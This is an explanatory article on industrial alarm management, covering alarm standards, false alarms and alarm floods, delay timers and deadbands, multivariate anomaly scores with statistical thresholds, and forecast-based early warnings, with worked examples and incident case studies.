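# Early Warning from Forecasts and Anomaly Scoring in Industrial Monitoring: False Alarms, Alarm Fatigue and Operator Trust

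## What is an industrial alarm, and when does an alarm system fail its operators?

Industrial alarm systems warn the people who run refineries, chemical works, power stations and gas plants that something has gone wrong and that they need to act. Most alarms sound a horn and display a message when a temperature, pressure or level passes a preset value. Engineers have since added warnings based on statistical models of how a healthy plant behaves and on forecasts of where the plant is heading. These are meant to give operators more time, because a model may respond to a developing fault before any single measurement reaches its limit. Earlier detection helps only if operators believe the warning and have time to deal with it, and ordinary alarms have often met neither condition.

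### The control room

A process plant usually has one or two operators at each console, facing a bank of screens. Thousands of sensors send measurements to a distributed control system, a network of computers that adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to hold each variable near its target. During normal operation the computers do nearly all of this work, while the operator watches trends, changes targets and talks to the people out on the plant. A separate safety instrumented system has its own sensors and logic. When a measurement reaches a dangerous value, this system trips the plant, shutting equipment down without waiting for an operator.

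Alarms belong in the gap between normal control and the trip. Suppose the liquid level in a vessel is rising by 2% of the vessel's height each minute, with the high-level alarm at 80% and the trip at 95%. The operator has seven and a half minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and correct it, including the time the level takes to respond. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. An alarm at 70% would give another five minutes, but the level may often pass 70% in normal operation. Setting any alarm limit means trading response time against needless warnings, and the same is true when alarms use statistical models or forecasts.

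In older control rooms each alarm needed a lamp, a wire and a space on the panel, so adding one often meant removing another. Distributed control systems, which spread from the 1980s, removed this constraint, because an engineer could add an alarm by typing in a measurement and a value. Some installers set limits at 20% and 80% of every variable's range out of habit, and hazard reviews and incident investigations added more alarms.

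### What counts as an alarm

The main American alarm standard, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and the international standard that grew out of it, IEC 62682, use the same definition of an alarm. *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains the definition phrase by phrase. An alarm must give an audible or visible indication, so a limit that only logs data or triggers an automatic action is not an alarm. The indication must go to the operator, not to an engineer or a manager. It must mark a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition, which rules out a message that a pump has stopped as planned. The condition must also require a timely response.

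The last requirement, that an alarm call for a response, matters most. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former inspector for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the practical rule that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define what the operator should do. HSE adds that the alarm limit must leave enough time to carry out the defined response before conditions get worse. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of companies that own or run industrial plants, gives a looser definition on its website, which mentions the indication and the abnormal condition but not the response. Many plants have in effect worked to the looser definition.

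ISA classes most notifications other than alarms as "alerts". exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains that an alert marks an abnormal condition that someone should assess or act on but that does not meet the criteria for an alarm, for instance because the action is not urgent. A prompt asks the operator for something the process is waiting for, such as a laboratory result. A status message reports that a step has finished. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 defined the alert but gave no guidance on handling it, which ISA later provided in a technical report, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023).

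### Three ways of warning

On a pump, a limit alarm sounds when the bearing temperature passes 90 °C. An anomaly score measures how far current data are from what a model has learned as normal. It might rise while the bearing is still at 75 °C, because the bearing normally runs at 60 °C under the current load and weather. A forecast-based warning gives an event and a time, such as a 70% probability that the bearing will pass 90 °C within the next hour. In each case, someone has chosen a threshold, the value of the measurement, score or probability above which the system issues a warning.

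A limit alarm usually comes with a known response, such as starting the standby pump. A high anomaly score does not show what will happen or when, so the operator must first find out what is unusual. Under ISA's definitions, that makes it an alert in most cases. A forecast-based warning can qualify as an alarm if the event is close and the plant has a procedure for it. Otherwise, it is also an alert. A plant that sends either kind to the alarm list without first deciding whether it is an alarm or an alert adds to the load on an operator who may already have too many alarms.

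### Four failures under one name

People who work with alarms often use "alarm fatigue" to mean anything wrong with an alarm system. The term covers at least four faults, which have different causes and remedies.

A false alarm is a warning with no matching abnormal event. For example, a broken level sensor may read 95% in a half-empty tank, or a model's anomaly score may rise because the plant has switched to a new grade of product. Preventing these alarms requires fixing the sensor, the model or the threshold.

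A nuisance alarm may be technically correct, but it needs no action or repeats needlessly. A common form is the chattering alarm, which switches on and off repeatedly because a variable is hovering around its limit. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, IOGP, 2024) lists others, including several sensors reporting the same condition and alarms that mark an ordinary change of equipment state. A short delay or a deadband (a margin by which the variable must fall back before the alarm clears) prevents much of the chattering without changing the limit.

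An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the safety arm of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Every alarm in a flood may be true. When a compressor trips, pressures, flows and temperatures across the unit pass their limits one after another and set off alarms as intended. Better detectors would not help here. Plants deal with floods by suppressing the alarms that predictably follow a known event and ranking the rest.

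A standing alarm stays active as long as its condition persists. Under the standards, it becomes stale after a long time, commonly 24 hours. Stale alarms are easy to tolerate because they make no noise, but they fill the list where new alarms appear. They are often a sign of neglected maintenance or of an alarm that should not exist.

### Overload and distrust

Too many alarms can overload operators, and too many needless ones can make them distrust the system. Overload happens when alarms arrive faster than an operator can work through them, and it ends when the rate drops. Alarms every few seconds will overload even an operator who is on the first day of the job and trusts the system completely. Distrust builds over months of alarms that came to nothing, and it can lead an operator to silence a true alarm without looking, even on a quiet night. Alarm fatigue, in the strict sense, is this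 slower process, in which operators respond more slowly, less often or less carefully after long exposure to many alarms that needed no action.

The IChemE Safety Centre measures alarm rates separately for stable running and for upsets. It reads a poor rate during stable running as a sign that operators will stop believing alarms and habitually ignore them. It reads a poor rate during an upset as a sign that operators will know there is a problem but abandon the alarm list and look for the cause by other means.

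IOGP compares two accidents to stress what they share, but their alarm systems failed operators in different ways. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, alarms came faster than operators could respond, and nothing distinguished the critical ones. At the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma in 2018, the day and night drillers both switched off the entire alarm system before a blowout. Their motive is inferred, but they probably did so because the system would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the accident. US investigators also concluded that the alarms would not have alerted the driller to the blowout even if they had been on, so the case is better evidence of how people treat a poor alarm system than of what happens when they ignore a good one.

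### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The best-known case of alarm overload is the explosion at the refinery that Texaco and Gulf jointly owned at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning strike that morning upset several parts of the plant. A control valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. With the outlet closed, liquid built up and eventually flowed into a knock-out drum, which catches liquid before gas goes on to the flare. Over several hours the operators failed to recognise that the drum was filling. It overfilled, and the explosion followed.

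HSE describes the staff as facing a barrage of alarms for five hours. Human Factors 101, drawing on the HSE investigation, puts the rate at more than one every two to three seconds. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each man would have had just under five seconds per alarm. Most of the 2,040 alarms were "high" priority, including many that were only for information, so the priorities did not help the operators find the few alarms that mattered.

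Operators who trusted every alarm would have faced the same 275 alarms, so none of this depends on a history of false alarms. HSE also blamed poor instrument maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences, screens that gave no overview of the process, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An operator with a clear overview might have noticed liquid going into a section and not coming out, regardless of the alarms.

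Repairs cost about £48 million, and a court fined the owners £200,000 plus costs. HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest, limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor, and not rely on an operator's response to an alarm for ultimate plant safety. In 1999 EEMUA published the first edition of its guide, EEMUA 191, with HSE's support, and it has shaped practice well beyond Britain.

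### The guideline rates

EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 all include numerical benchmarks that a plant can use to judge its alarm system. The IChemE Safety Centre collected these benchmarks in 2021 and noted which body recommends each one.

| Measure | Guideline | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per console in ten minutes, steady running | about 1; above 2 is poor | IEC, ISA, EEMUA |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | IEC, ISA |
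| Share of time in flood | under 1% | IEC, ISA |
| Stale alarms | under 5 | IEC, ISA |
| Stale alarms | under 10 | EEMUA |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1%, at most 5% | IEC, ISA |
| Priority of alarms that sound | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | IEC, ISA, EEMUA |

One alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day. This rate assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, take corrective action and see the measurement start returning to normal before being ready for the next. How well that assumption matches what operators can actually handle is an empirical question. Accounts of EEMUA's figure for upsets differ. Human Factors 101 gives fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, while the IChemE Safety Centre gives a looser limit of 20. In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 times the rate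 at which an alarm flood begins.

These figures are recommendations, and the IChemE Safety Centre warns that they suit large process plants with a central control room; smaller sites and other industries need to adjust them. The average can also hide bursts of alarms, since a console that receives 100 alarms in ten minutes and 44 over the rest of the day still meets the target of one per ten minutes.

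That weakness came up after a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. Operators received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the accident, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, and as many as 281 in a single ten-minute period, according to AIHA (2024), the American industrial hygiene association. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the excess alarms contributed to delays and errors in the response. According to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, covering their number, duration, alarm count and peak rate.

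### Which editions are in force

The current international standard is the second edition of IEC 62682, published in December 2022. It replaced the 2014 edition with only minor technical changes. Europe adopted it as EN IEC 62682:2023 and gave countries until 12 January 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to the foreword to IEC's European edition. The EEMUA figures above come from the third edition of EEMUA 191, published in 2013, which the fourth edition replaced in November 2024. The fourth edition aligns the guide's terms with the standards and adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

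It is less clear which edition of ISA-18.2 is current. The second edition dates from 2016, and the ISA committee began work on a third in December 2022. The CSB's request still referred to the 2016 text when the board voted on the request's status in May 2025, but the American National Standards Institute's web store now labels that edition "Historical" in its listing of ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). Anyone who needs to cite ISA-18.2 in a contract or a safety case should ask ISA which text applies. HSE's guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also still lists older editions of other standards documents, namely the 2015 European standard and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

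## How do limit alarms and anomaly scores decide that something is wrong?

Limit alarms and anomaly scores both compare a number with a threshold. Noise, a change of load or a poorly fitted model can push the number over the threshold while the plant is healthy. Engineers have several rules for ignoring such crossings, but each rule delays the alarm or reduces sensitivity when a fault is real.

### Limits and deadbands

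For a vessel with a high-level alarm set at 80%, the control system reads the level at regular intervals and raises an alarm when a reading exceeds that limit. Surface ripples and instrument noise scatter the readings, so a true level of 79% will sometimes read 81%. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, describe the trade-off between false alarms and late ones with two probabilities: the chance q that a single reading exceeds the limit while the plant is healthy, and the chance p that it does so during a fault. Raising the limit lowers both, so there are fewer false alarms but faults take longer to detect.

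A deadband is a gap between the value that raises an alarm and the value that clears it. Suppose the level settles exactly at its 80% limit, and noise puts each reading above or below the limit with equal chance. Without a deadband, a new alarm begins whenever a reading above the limit follows one below it, on average once in four readings. If the alarm instead clears only at 78%, and one reading in 50 falls that low, it stays on for 50 readings on average and off for two, so a new alarm begins about once in 52 readings.

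A deadband does not prevent the first alarm, and it keeps that alarm on the list for longer. Musa's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* gives EEMUA's recommended settings as a share of the instrument's range: 5% for flow, 2% for level and pressure, and 1% for temperature. Engineers then need to tune these settings to the signal.

### The delay timer

A delay timer holds the alarm back until several readings in a row have exceeded the limit. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, gives the example of a motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. The timer prevents an alarm during this normal surge but still allows one if the current stays high, which is a problem.

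Requiring several readings in a row above the limit before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Suppose each reading is independent of the one before, and a healthy reading exceeds the limit with probability q = 0.05. The probability that n given readings in a row all exceed it is then qⁿ, which for n = 3 is 0.05³ = 0.000125. At one reading a minute, a healthy plant produces about 72 readings above the limit each day, but a run of three only about once every five or six days.

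The cost is a later alarm when the fault is real. Write Eₙ for the average number of readings until n in a row exceed the limit during a fault. The system first needs n − 1 in a row, which takes Eₙ₋₁ readings on average, and then one more. With probability p that reading also exceeds the limit and the alarm sounds; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the count starts again from zero. This gives

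Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ, which rearranges to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/p.

Starting from E₀ = 0, the result is

Eₙ = (1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9, the average delay is 1.1 readings without a timer and 3.7 with n = 3. Wang and Chen (2014), in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, use the same formula. Adnan and colleagues count a fault caught on its first reading as a delay of zero, so their figures are one lower.

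At one reading a minute, the timer takes up about 2.6 of the seven and a half minutes the vessel's operator has between the alarm and the trip. At one reading a second, it takes up less than three seconds. The delay also depends heavily on the size of the fault. If a mild fault puts only half the readings above the limit, it takes 14 readings on average to get three in a row above it. A 20-reading timer takes about 22 readings on average when 99% of readings are above the limit, and about 72 when 90% are.

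Timers can work very well against short spikes. Wang and Chen studied an alarm at a large power plant in Shandong, China, that sounded when the spread between 54 temperature sensors on a generator exceeded 8 degrees. It sounded 1,117 times in 24 hours, nearly eight times the 144 alarms a day that the guidelines suggest for a whole console. Every alarm lasted less than six seconds, so a 20-second timer removes them all, and a six-second one would too.

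### When readings are not independent

The factor qⁿ is correct only if readings are independent, and real measurements often aren't. A level that is high now will probably still be high a second later. Suppose a healthy reading exceeds the limit 5% of the time, but the reading after it then exceeds the limit with probability 0.8. The chance of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, so a timer that requires three in a row cuts the false-alarm probability by only about a third. With independent readings, it would cut it 400-fold. Sampling faster shortens the timer's delay but also makes neighbouring readings more alike, so engineers have to set the timer by how long the plant's fluctuations last rather than by a count of readings.

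According to *Delay-Timer Alarm Design for Uncertain Chemical Systems*, a feedback control loop introduces strong correlations even where the uncontrolled process has none, while most studies of alarm design assume uncorrelated signals. Wang and Chen found an example in a heater whose water level swung back and forth across its limit and raised 244 alarms in a day. Only 101 of them came back within 20 seconds of clearing, so a 20-second timer would have left more than half of the alarms in place. The alarm had behaved this way for over six months, and operators did not respond to it. Wang and Chen dealt with this by detecting the regular oscillation and lengthening the timer to match, up to the longest delay the plant could accept.

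### Limits that depend on the plant's state

Even without noise, an alarm limit can cause false alarms if it suits one way of running the plant but not another. *Applying alarm management* (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) describes a hot-water system that runs at 70 °C by day and heats itself to 85 °C each night to kill microbes. Its alarm limits change with the stage of this daily cycle.

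| State of the system | Low-temperature alarm | High-temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | off | off |
| First warm-up to 70 °C | off | off |
| Normal running at 70 °C | below 65 °C | above 75 °C |
| Heating from 70 to 85 °C | below 65 °C | off |
| Sanitising at 85 °C | below 80 °C | above 95 °C |
| Cooling from 85 to 70 °C | below 65 °C | off |

A single high limit of 75 °C would sound every night, and one of 95 °C would miss most daytime overheating. State-based alarms avoid both problems, but they need extra logic that someone has to write, test and maintain, and that logic can silence a true alarm. If the heater fails to shut off at 85 °C, for example, no high alarm sounds until the system moves on to the sanitising step. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) treats deadbands and delays as part of basic design and leaves state-based alarms to a separate report on enhanced methods.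 Alford and colleagues advise plants to exhaust the basic methods first.

### Measurements that move together

Even a limit that suits the operating state applies to only one measurement. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a pump feeding water to a boiler, with a high-flow alarm at 560 tonnes an hour. When the water level in the boiler fell sharply, the control system increased the flow past 560. The electric current of the smaller pump upstream had risen in the usual proportion to the flow, so an operator could tell from the two measurements together that the main pump was healthy.

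On a graph of current against flow, healthy operation forms a narrow band along a sloping line. Separate limits on the two measurements form a rectangle over that band. The corners of the rectangle include points that no healthy pump would produce, such as high flow with low current, and these raise no alarm. A healthy pump working hard moves outside the rectangle and triggers a false alarm.

Setting a separate limit for each measurement also produces more alarms as measurements are added. If each of 50 independent measurements exceeds its limit 1% of the time, at least one will exceed its limit about 40% of the time. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites both problems as reasons to monitor measurements jointly, as most anomaly scores do.

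### T-squared and squared prediction error

To build an anomaly score, engineers fit a model to data from healthy operation, compute a score for each new reading or window of readings, and choose a threshold. The oldest method still in wide use relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the healthy data vary most. On the pump, the main direction is flow and current rising together.

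PCA first rescales each measurement by subtracting its healthy average and dividing by its healthy standard deviation. It then keeps the a directions that account for most of the variation and ignores the rest. Two numbers describe a new reading x. The first, Hotelling's T-squared, measures how far the reading lies from the centre along the directions that PCA kept:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

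Here tᵢ is the reading's position along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of the healthy data in that direction. Dividing by the variance makes a given movement count for less where the plant normally moves a lot. The second number, the squared prediction error (SPE), measures what the model leaves out:

SPE = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₘ − x̂ₘ)²

The values x̂ are the m measurements as the model rebuilds them from the retained directions alone.

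If the pump's flow and current have a correlation of 0.95, the variance is 1.95 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.05 across it. If the model keeps only the first direction, a reading with both measurements two standard deviations above average has a T² of 8/1.95 = 4.1 and an SPE of zero. A 99% limit on T² would be about 6.6, so this reading would not trigger a warning. A reading with flow 1.5 standard deviations above average and current 1.5 below, perhaps because the flow meter has drifted, has a T² of zero, and neither measurement would cross a limit set at two standard deviations. But its SPE is 4.5, 90 times the healthy average of 0.05.

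*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) therefore recommends using both scores together. Engineers can also find out which measurements raised either score by splitting it into contributions from the individual measurements, as *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) does.

A joint score may respond before any limit alarm because it can include the controllers' actions. The monitor in *OperAItor* (2026), built for a simulated chemical process, takes 42 inputs, made up of 34 measurements and the outputs of controllers. If a cooler slowly fouls, the controller opens the cooling valve wider, which keeps the temperature on target. The temperature alarm does not sound, but the valve position drifts from its usual relation to the other variables.

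### Reconstruction errors and forecast residuals

SPE is the simplest example of a reconstruction error. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild it, does the same job for nonlinear relationships. The usual score is the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, SPE/m. Engineers train the network only on healthy data, hoping it will rebuild unfamiliar data badly, but it can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar data well. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), on detecting attacks on industrial control systems, cautions that reconstruction error gives no formal guarantee of separating attacks from normal operation.

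Another family of scores uses a forecasting model. The model predicts the next value from recent ones, the system waits for the measurement, and the residual is the difference r = y − ŷ. With a single measurement, the score is usually the absolute value |r|. For several measurements, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use half the squared Mahalanobis distance,

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

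where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residuals in healthy operation. A given error then counts for more in a measurement that the model normally predicts well. T² has the same form, with positions along the PCA directions in place of residuals.

A score based on forecast error is still an anomaly score. Suppose that at 14:00 a model predicts a bearing temperature of 76 °C for 14:10, and at 14:10 the sensor reads 81 °C. The 5 °C residual is the difference between the current temperature and the one the model expected, but it does not predict the temperature at 15:00. To issue a forecast-based warning, the system would have to make that prediction and compare it with the 90 °C limit. The residual may still reveal a problem early, because 81 °C is well below the limit.

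Scoring anomalies by residuals works poorly for faults that are easy to predict. If a sensor sticks at one value, the forecast soon matches its readings almost perfectly. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) inserted artificial faults into building electricity data. Stuck and flat readings were among the faults that every model they tried detected poorly.

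### Percentile thresholds

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score a set of healthy data and take a high percentile. Wen and Chen use the 95th percentile of the training scores unless they state otherwise, so 5% of those healthy windows lie above the threshold. If future healthy data behave the same way, a system that scores one window a minute will flag 0.05 × 1,440 = 72 windows a day on a healthy machine. Neighbouring windows often share most of their data, so the 72 flags may arrive in a few clusters, but they equal half of the guideline's 144 alarms a day. Twenty such machines would produce 1,440 flags a day. At the 99.9th percentile, each machine would have about 1.4 flagged windows a day, but the higher threshold misses more faults, and estimating that percentile takes several thousand healthy scores.

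A percentile threshold guarantees the share of flagged windows only in the data used to set it. If the model was fitted to the same data, their scores tend to be too low, which makes the threshold too strict for new data. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* therefore fits the model on one part of the healthy data and sets the limits on another. Engineers can also calculate limits for T² and SPE from theory, but the usual formulas assume normally distributed data. In *OperAItor*, the theoretical T² limit was 42.1 and the limit set from healthy simulations was 67.9, so the theoretical limit would have flagged more healthy readings than intended. The two SPE limits were closer, at 4.78 and 5.07. The monitor in *OperAItor* confirms a fault only after three exceedances in a row, which is a delay timer applied to a score.

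False alarms also add up when the same equipment has several scores. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, computes a separate T² for each of five phases of a transmission's factory test. If each T² chart has a 1% false-alarm rate and the charts are independent, the chance that a good transmission fails at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The plant has to choose the overall rate first and use it to calculate the rate for each chart.

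### Extreme-value and conformal thresholds

A plant that wants one false alarm in 10,000 scores may not have enough healthy data to find that percentile directly. Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the largest scores and extend it. They take a moderately high starting value u, collect the k scores out of N that exceed it, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the tails of a wide range of distributions, to the amounts by which they do so. For a target false-alarm probability α, the threshold is

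z = u + (σ/γ)[(αN/k)^(−γ) − 1],

where σ and γ are the fitted scale and shape of the tail. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 scores exceed u = 10, with σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. A false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 then calls for a threshold of about 24. The guarantee is approximate. It depends on the fitted curve remaining correct beyond the largest scores seen, and on the tail staying the same. Shi and colleagues describe a streaming version called SPOT, which keeps refitting the curve as data arrive and leaves out the values it has flagged.

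Conformal methods give a firmer guarantee by ranking scores instead of fitting a curve. The system stores n scores from healthy data that the model has not trained on. When a new score arrives, it counts how many stored scores are at least as high and computes

p-value = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

If three of 199 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. If the new reading is healthy and comes from the same conditions as the stored ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A rule that warns when the p-value is α or less therefore raises a false alarm with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. With n stored scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 needs at least 999 stored scores.

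*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that the guaranteed false-alarm rate comes from the calibration, not from the detector. A detector that returned random numbers would keep the promised rate but detect nothing. The rate also applies per score rather than per shift. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* sets α at 0.001 on data sampled every ten seconds, which means eight or nine false alarms a day on average.

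The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the healthy scores would make no statistical difference. Time series often violate this condition because readings taken hours apart tend to be more alike than readings taken months apart. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to past forecast errors that resemble current ones. The false-alarm rate then stays below α plus a penalty, which grows with the difference between the past errors and the new one. A plant cannot measure this penalty directly, so the method reduces the effect of changing conditions but does not restore the original guarantee.

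### When a healthy plant changes

All these thresholds depend on the healthy data the engineers collected. A new product grade, a hot summer or a replaced valve can move the plant into a harmless state that those data don't cover, where every score may be high. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* that, on a gas compressor at an oil and gas company, the monitored values change much more often because the operating state has changed than because of early damage.

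Shi and colleagues measured this kind of threshold failure in five detectors, using recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores should flag about 1% of normal readings. In the test period, it flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings for four of the detectors and 1.3% for the fifth. The recordings do not show what physical change was responsible. On another test plant, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.19%, which would produce more than four times as many false alarms as intended.

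One remedy is to fit a separate model or threshold to each operating state, as with the hot-water system, which works for states the engineers know about. Another is to keep updating the reference data, but a lasting fault can then become part of what the system treats as normal. One of the simulated attacks on SWaT lasted ten hours, and a reference that took in the previous 12 hours of data included part of it. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, Shi and colleagues found seven in which scores had stayed high for most of the recording. Updating improved the separation of attacks from normal operation in four of these and slightly worsened it in the other three. In the remaining eight, where the old reference still fitted, updating worsened every result.

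The updates in those 15 comparisons paused while warnings were unusually frequent, but that did not always keep attack data out of the updates. Pausing can also prolong false alarms, because a harmless new state that triggers many warnings can stop the update that would end them. When a bearing wears over months, each update may accept a little more wear as normal without any warning to pause it. Someone who knows that the plant changed grade on Tuesday can judge whether a change in the readings is harmless faster than is possible from the scores alone.

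### What the operator still has to find out

Each variable's contribution to T² or SPE helps the operator narrow down what caused a high score, but more than one cause may still fit. High flow with low current, for example, could mean a drifting meter or a damaged pump. Witulska and colleagues list the consequences when a system reports a change without identifying the variable or relationship that changed: diagnosis is harder, many signals need manual checking, response is slower and people have less confidence in the system.

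The size of the score also does not measure the danger. The drifted flow meter gave an SPE 90 times its healthy average, yet a technician can recalibrate it without urgency, while a small crack in a shaft may barely raise the score. A p-value of 0.001 means that a healthy plant would produce a score at least this high one time in 1,000. It does not mean a 99.9% chance of a fault, because that chance also depends on how common faults are.

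A bearing that will fail within the hour can have the same anomaly score as one that will run until the next overhaul. *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm* (2025) deals with measurements for which a limit alarm comes too late to prevent an accident. It estimates the time left before a measurement reaches its limit by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. This is a forecast, whereas an anomaly score describes the present state.

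## How does a warning based on a forecast work?

The simplest forecast a plant can base a warning on is how long a measurement will take to reach its alarm limit at its current rate of change. A single tank can illustrate what this forecast adds to a limit alarm and an anomaly score.

### One tank, three ways of warning

At 14:30 a tank is 70% full, and its high-level alarm is set at 90%. The level has been rising by 0.5 percentage points a minute. Because the readings are noisy, this estimated rate has a standard error of 0.2 points a minute.

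The limit alarm is silent, and it will stay silent until the level reaches 90%, however fast the tank is filling.

An anomaly score that takes account of the rate of change may already be high. If the level rarely changes by more than 0.2 points a minute in healthy operation, a rise of 0.5 points a minute is unusual. The score tells the operator that the tank is behaving oddly, but not whether or when it will reach its limit. A level falling at the same speed could produce the same score.

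A straight-line forecast divides the remaining 20 points by 0.5 and puts the crossing 40 minutes away, at 15:10. To cross within h minutes, the level must rise by at least 20/h points a minute. If the error in the rate follows a normal distribution, the probability of that is

P(crossing within h minutes) = Φ((0.5 − 20/h) / 0.2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Minutes ahead | Forecast level | Standard error of the level | Chance that the alarm has sounded |
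|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 points | under 1% |
| 30 | 85% | 6 points | 20% |
| 40 | 90% | 8 points | 50% |
| 60 | 100% | 12 points | 80% |

The uncertainty is lopsided. There is a 10% chance that the crossing comes within 26 minutes and a 10% chance that it takes more than 82. This range is too narrow because it assumes that the true rate stays constant for the next hour and accounts only for the error in measuring it.

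### A planned fill

Now suppose the operator started the rise on purpose, to bring the tank from 70% to 80%, and the pump will stop at 14:50. The readings at 14:30 are the same as before, so the anomaly score is the same. The straight-line forecast still gives a crossing at 15:10, so forecasting alone does not prevent this false alarm.

A forecast that takes the transfer schedule as an input instead predicts that the level will reach 80% at 14:50 and stay there, with almost no chance of an alarm unless the pump fails to stop. If the level is still rising at 14:55, the schedule no longer explains the rise, and the forecast should go back to the straight line, which now predicts an alarm in 15 minutes. Engineers could also give the schedule to the anomaly-scoring model so that it doesn't flag the fill.

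### Forecasting the measurements and applying the alarm rule

Some systems extend the tank calculation to many sensors. A model forecasts each measurement some minutes ahead, and a second step checks whether the forecast values would set off an alarm. Villalobos, Suykens and Illarramendi (2021), in *A flexible alarm prediction system for smart manufacturing scenarios*, describe such a system for an extruder, a machine that melts and shapes plastic, at a bottle factory.

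Their forecaster is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a series in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. It takes the last 300 minutes of readings from 11 temperature sensors, averaged by the minute, and forecasts the next five minutes. To forecast ten and 15 minutes ahead, the system feeds the network's forecasts back in as if they were measurements, so errors build up. With readings scaled from −1 to 1, the root-mean-square error roughly doubled from 0.0085 at five minutes to 0.0174 at 15. A much simpler linear model had a smaller average absolute error at five and ten minutes but a larger one at 15. Villalobos and colleagues chose the neural network partly because the linear model needs refitting before every forecast.

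The second step uses a separate classifier for each of three alarms. Each classifier takes as input a 100-minute window of recent measurements with the forecast at the end. An alarm with a simple rule, such as plastic below 170 °C, does not need a classifier, since a program can compare the forecast with 170. An earlier system for the bearings of a steel-production machine worked this way. Classifiers are meant for conditions that nobody can write as a limit, such as a melted heating element or a broken sensor cable.

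For all three alarms, the classifier scored a window with an alarm higher than a window without one at least 97% of the time. This shows little about forecasting, because a window counts as positive if the alarm sounded anywhere in its 100 minutes. One alarm therefore makes 100 successive windows positive, but it falls in the last 15 minutes, the part that a live system would have to forecast, in only 15 of them. For two of the three alarms, the result was the same to five decimal places whether the classifier received real measurements or forecasts.

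A single predicted path also gives only a yes or a no. To get a probability, the model has to produce many possible paths, and the system calculates the share that cross the limit at any point. Counting only the paths that end above the limit would understate the risk, because a level can cross the limit and fall back. If a level wanders at random with no trend, it is twice as likely to touch the limit at some point in the next hour as to be above it when the hour ends.

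### Forecasts from process equations

Engineers can also calculate the forecast from equations for the process. The tank's rate of rise is its inflow minus its outflow, divided by its capacity. When an operator opens a drain, the calculated rate changes immediately, but a line fitted to past levels needs several minutes of new readings to reflect the change. *A Method of Proactive Model-Based Alarm System Design* uses such equations to simulate the plant over a future period that moves forward with time.

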